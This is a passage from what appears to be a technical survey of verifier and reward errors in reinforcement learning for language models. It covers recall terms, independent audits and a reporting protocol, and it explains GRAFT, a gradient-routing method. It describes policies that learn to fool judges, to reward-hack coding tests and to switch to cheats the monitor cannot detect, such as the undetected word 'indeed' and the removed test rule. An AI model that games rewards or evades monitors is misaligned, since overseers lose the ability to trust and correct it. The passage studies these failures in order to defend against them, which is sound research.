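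Cai and others further reduced the amount of checking by sending only about 10% of the rejections to a small verifier. They used the results to estimate how often the rule was wrong and adjusted the updates to match. When the errors depended on format, the trained model scored 31.2 with the adjustment and 20.4 without it. In a different study, where the reference answers were wrong, the correction failed even with the true error rates.

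Counting unreadable text as failure works for required content, such as a final answer or a reference list, but works badly for individual sentences in an essay. An extractor may return nothing for an opinion, a transition or a question, and penalizing these would teach the policy to write a list of facts.

### In the reward: adding a recall term

A recall term, such as the checklist of Li and colleagues, lowers the reward when a response leaves out something it should contain. Preparing the checklist and the reward models takes about 20 hours, but designers can reuse both in later runs. Scoring then needs no searches and took 57 seconds when the steps ran one after another, compared with 198 for FActScore and 235 for VeriScore.

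A reward for recall also needs a precision term. When Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded recall alone, the policy's padded explanations scored 0.974 on new situations, while the true reward was 0.692. In their second implementation, the recall-only verifier did more damage (0.122) than the one that rewarded citing enough features (0.083).

A recall term would have helped most with responses that left out required content, such as the empty answers. It would have done little about false claims that were hedged.

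### During training: an independent score

Someone found several of the faults in the table by scoring the same responses in a second way. This check can use a sample of the responses. With 300 sampled responses per checkpoint, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 2.9 percentage points, so an eight-point change between two checkpoints would usually stand out. Zhang's audit of weak programming tests needed only 16 samples per task to predict where wrong programs would earn rewards. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of those errors.

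A second language model judge may share the first one's weaknesses. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, policies trained against judges that reasoned before answering also learned to fool the separate judge used for evaluation, and their outputs won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. An independent score is more convincing if it comes from a different kind of source, such as exact answers, extra tests or people's behavior. Wen and colleagues found that TikTok users with the rewriter reworded their searches less often than users without it. This is good evidence that the rewrites were useful, although it wouldn't reveal whether they were slowly getting longer.

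Another check is to reword the policy's responses and score them again. In one experiment in the survey, researchers used GRPO to train a policy against a model that scored its reasoning steps. When they rephrased the responses, the reward gain shrank by 43%, so much of it had come from the wording. An auditor could apply the same check to claim extraction by restating every hedged claim plainly and measuring how far the factuality score falls, both before and after training.

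### During training: coverage on current outputs

Error rates measured before training can go out of date. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that works without reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one. That comparison involved no reinforcement learning. But in a training run that used the policy's own majority answer as the reference, the accuracy of the reward fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

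Remeasuring coverage requires counting all the false claims in a sample of current responses, including those the extractor missed. Prasad and colleagues did this for their probes, but the factuality studies that use text extractors have no equivalent figures. A team could get these figures by having people, or a slower and more thorough extractor, go through a hundred full responses every few hundred training steps.

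### During training: metrics outside the reward

Simple counts can reveal a change that the reward doesn't register. At TikTok, length and cut-off rate revealed such a change, and Wen and colleagues now use metrics like these to decide which models to deploy. The right count depends on the fault. In the access-control task, the padding showed up in the number of cited features but not in length.

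For hidden claims, the obvious check is to track hedging. Goyal counted phrases such as "may" and "suggests" in the medical answers, though to test whether the policy had become less cautious late in training. The count was 4.18 per 1,000 characters before training, 4.05 at the best checkpoint and 4.23 at the end. For a smaller model, the counts were 4.26, 4.73 and 4.34. The citation reward did not encourage hedging in either model, so these figures mainly show how much the count varies without such encouragement. A steady rise well beyond that range in a factuality run would be worth investigating.

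None of these counts shows whether a change is harmful. When the share of references with a DOI fell by 40 percentage points, people still had to work out what the drop meant.

### GRAFT: changing where the model learns

Subtracting reward when a monitor detects bad behavior can teach a model to avoid detection. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRAFT, a method that uses the monitor without changing the reward.

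GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small groups of new neurons to every layer, one to keep and one to discard. Training treats responses differently depending on the monitor's verdict.

1. If the monitor doesn't flag a response, the update changes both groups.
2. If the monitor flags it, the update changes only the disposable group, at double strength. The doubling keeps the total push toward flagged responses about the same, since otherwise the monitor would act as a hidden penalty.
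3. In separate *anchor* training, the disposable group is switched off and only the permanent group learns, so that the model still works without the other one.
4. After training, the developers delete the disposable group.

One of the smaller experiments illustrates the problem GRAFT addresses. A model gets 1.0 for naming the color of a banana correctly and, through a flaw in the reward, an extra 0.1 for each word such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor catches "actually" but not "indeed". A heavy penalty on flagged answers eliminates "actually", but an answer with "indeed" still earns 1.1. If the other three answers in a group of four earn 1.0, GRPO gives the one with "indeed" an advantage of +1.73. The penalized policy learned to use "indeed" consistently. Under GRAFT, the two words still earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the undetected one.

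The main experiment used the Countdown-Code puzzles with Qwen3-8B. Like Khalifa and colleagues, Ward and colleagues first primed the model with examples that included some cheating. Their monitor caught every case in which the model replaced the test with one that always passes, but it caught no other kind of cheating.

| | Share of responses that cheat |
| --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
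| Penalty on detected cheating | About 26% |
| Both groups of neurons, but no routing | About 22% |
| GRAFT, after deleting the disposable group | 1.6% |

The penalized policy learned to remove the rule that each number may appear only once, though it never replaced the whole test. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the policy was honest. GRAFT also improved puzzle solving. Ward and colleagues report a gain of roughly 16 percentage points over the starting model, but their detailed results (79.2% against 60.2%) give 19.

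GRAFT removes cheating that the monitor can't detect, even though undetected cheats still update the permanent group. In this experiment, the policy produced hardly any undetected cheats because it had already learned the detectable one, which earned full reward, and the other kinds could earn no more. Ward and colleagues suggest two further mechanisms for cases where undetected cheats do occur, both involving the disposable neurons taking over what the permanent ones would otherwise learn, but describe their evidence as limited.

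They also trained Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained reward hacking, with labels on a fifth of the hacked ones. When a prompt told the finished model to cheat, it did so on none of 99 tasks. Qwen3-32B before this training cheated on about 30%, as did a model trained only on honest sessions, and a model trained without routing cheated on about 80%. The experiment used imitation training, with one seed per method. Without the prompt, most methods cheated rarely and GRAFT had no clear advantage.

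GRAFT often does worse on the intended task than a penalty, partly because deleting neurons can delete useful skills. If the policy starts cheating on every response, it has no honest successes left to learn from. GRAFT can also fail to remove the undetected behavior. In one small arithmetic environment, swapping which words the monitor could detect left the final model cheating about 60% of the time. When only half of the Countdown-Code prompts allowed cheating, a simpler method that asks for cheating during training and drops the request afterward worked as well as GRAFT.

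The researchers used simple rules as monitors, chose the rules' blind spots, and picked the environments because penalties fail there. The experiments therefore don't show how often penalties fail in ordinary training, or how GRAFT works with a language-model monitor. GRAFT also needs a monitor that catches at least some of the bad behavior. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a related attempt to do without labeled examples, which suppressed only about 63% of hacking.

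No one has tried GRAFT on claims that an extractor misses. A plausible version would use a fast extractor for the reward and a slow, thorough one as the monitor. When the two disagree on a response, the updates from that response would go to the disposable neurons.

### What to report

Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe their verifiers well enough for others to reproduce the errors, and they propose a reporting protocol. Its main items apply directly to the cases above and in earlier sections.

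| What to report | Where it would help |
| --- | --- |
| The verifier's version, extraction settings, coverage and output cap | Mathematics checkers, where settings moved acceptance of right answers from 53.8% to 95.2% |
| False positives and false negatives on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training | The weak medical judge, whose wrong new credits rose from 39% to 65% |
| A trusted reward beside the training reward, with the best and final checkpoints | Rubric training, where quality peaked before the reward did |
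| Results from several seeds | The formatting exploit that appeared in one of 16 runs |
| Results with random and format-only rewards, and from more than one model family | Qwen2.5-Math, which improved when rewarded only for using a box |
| Imitation data filtered by the true reward | Countdown-Code, where 1.2% of the examples cheated |

The protocol also advises against relying on entropy, one of TikTok's stability metrics, as a sign of healthy training.

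The request for coverage is useful but should be more specific, because a single figure for the whole pipeline can mask a poor extractor when the verifier is good. Reporting the share of planted errors that survives each hand-over between stages would solve this with little extra work.

Gupta and Joshi also compared the defenses and found that researchers had tested almost all of them against only one kind of error. Methods that correct for known error rates, for instance, have not been tested against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. Only seven studies tested a defense against such false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. None of the defenses they compared had been tested with an extractor that skipped a false claim because of its wording.
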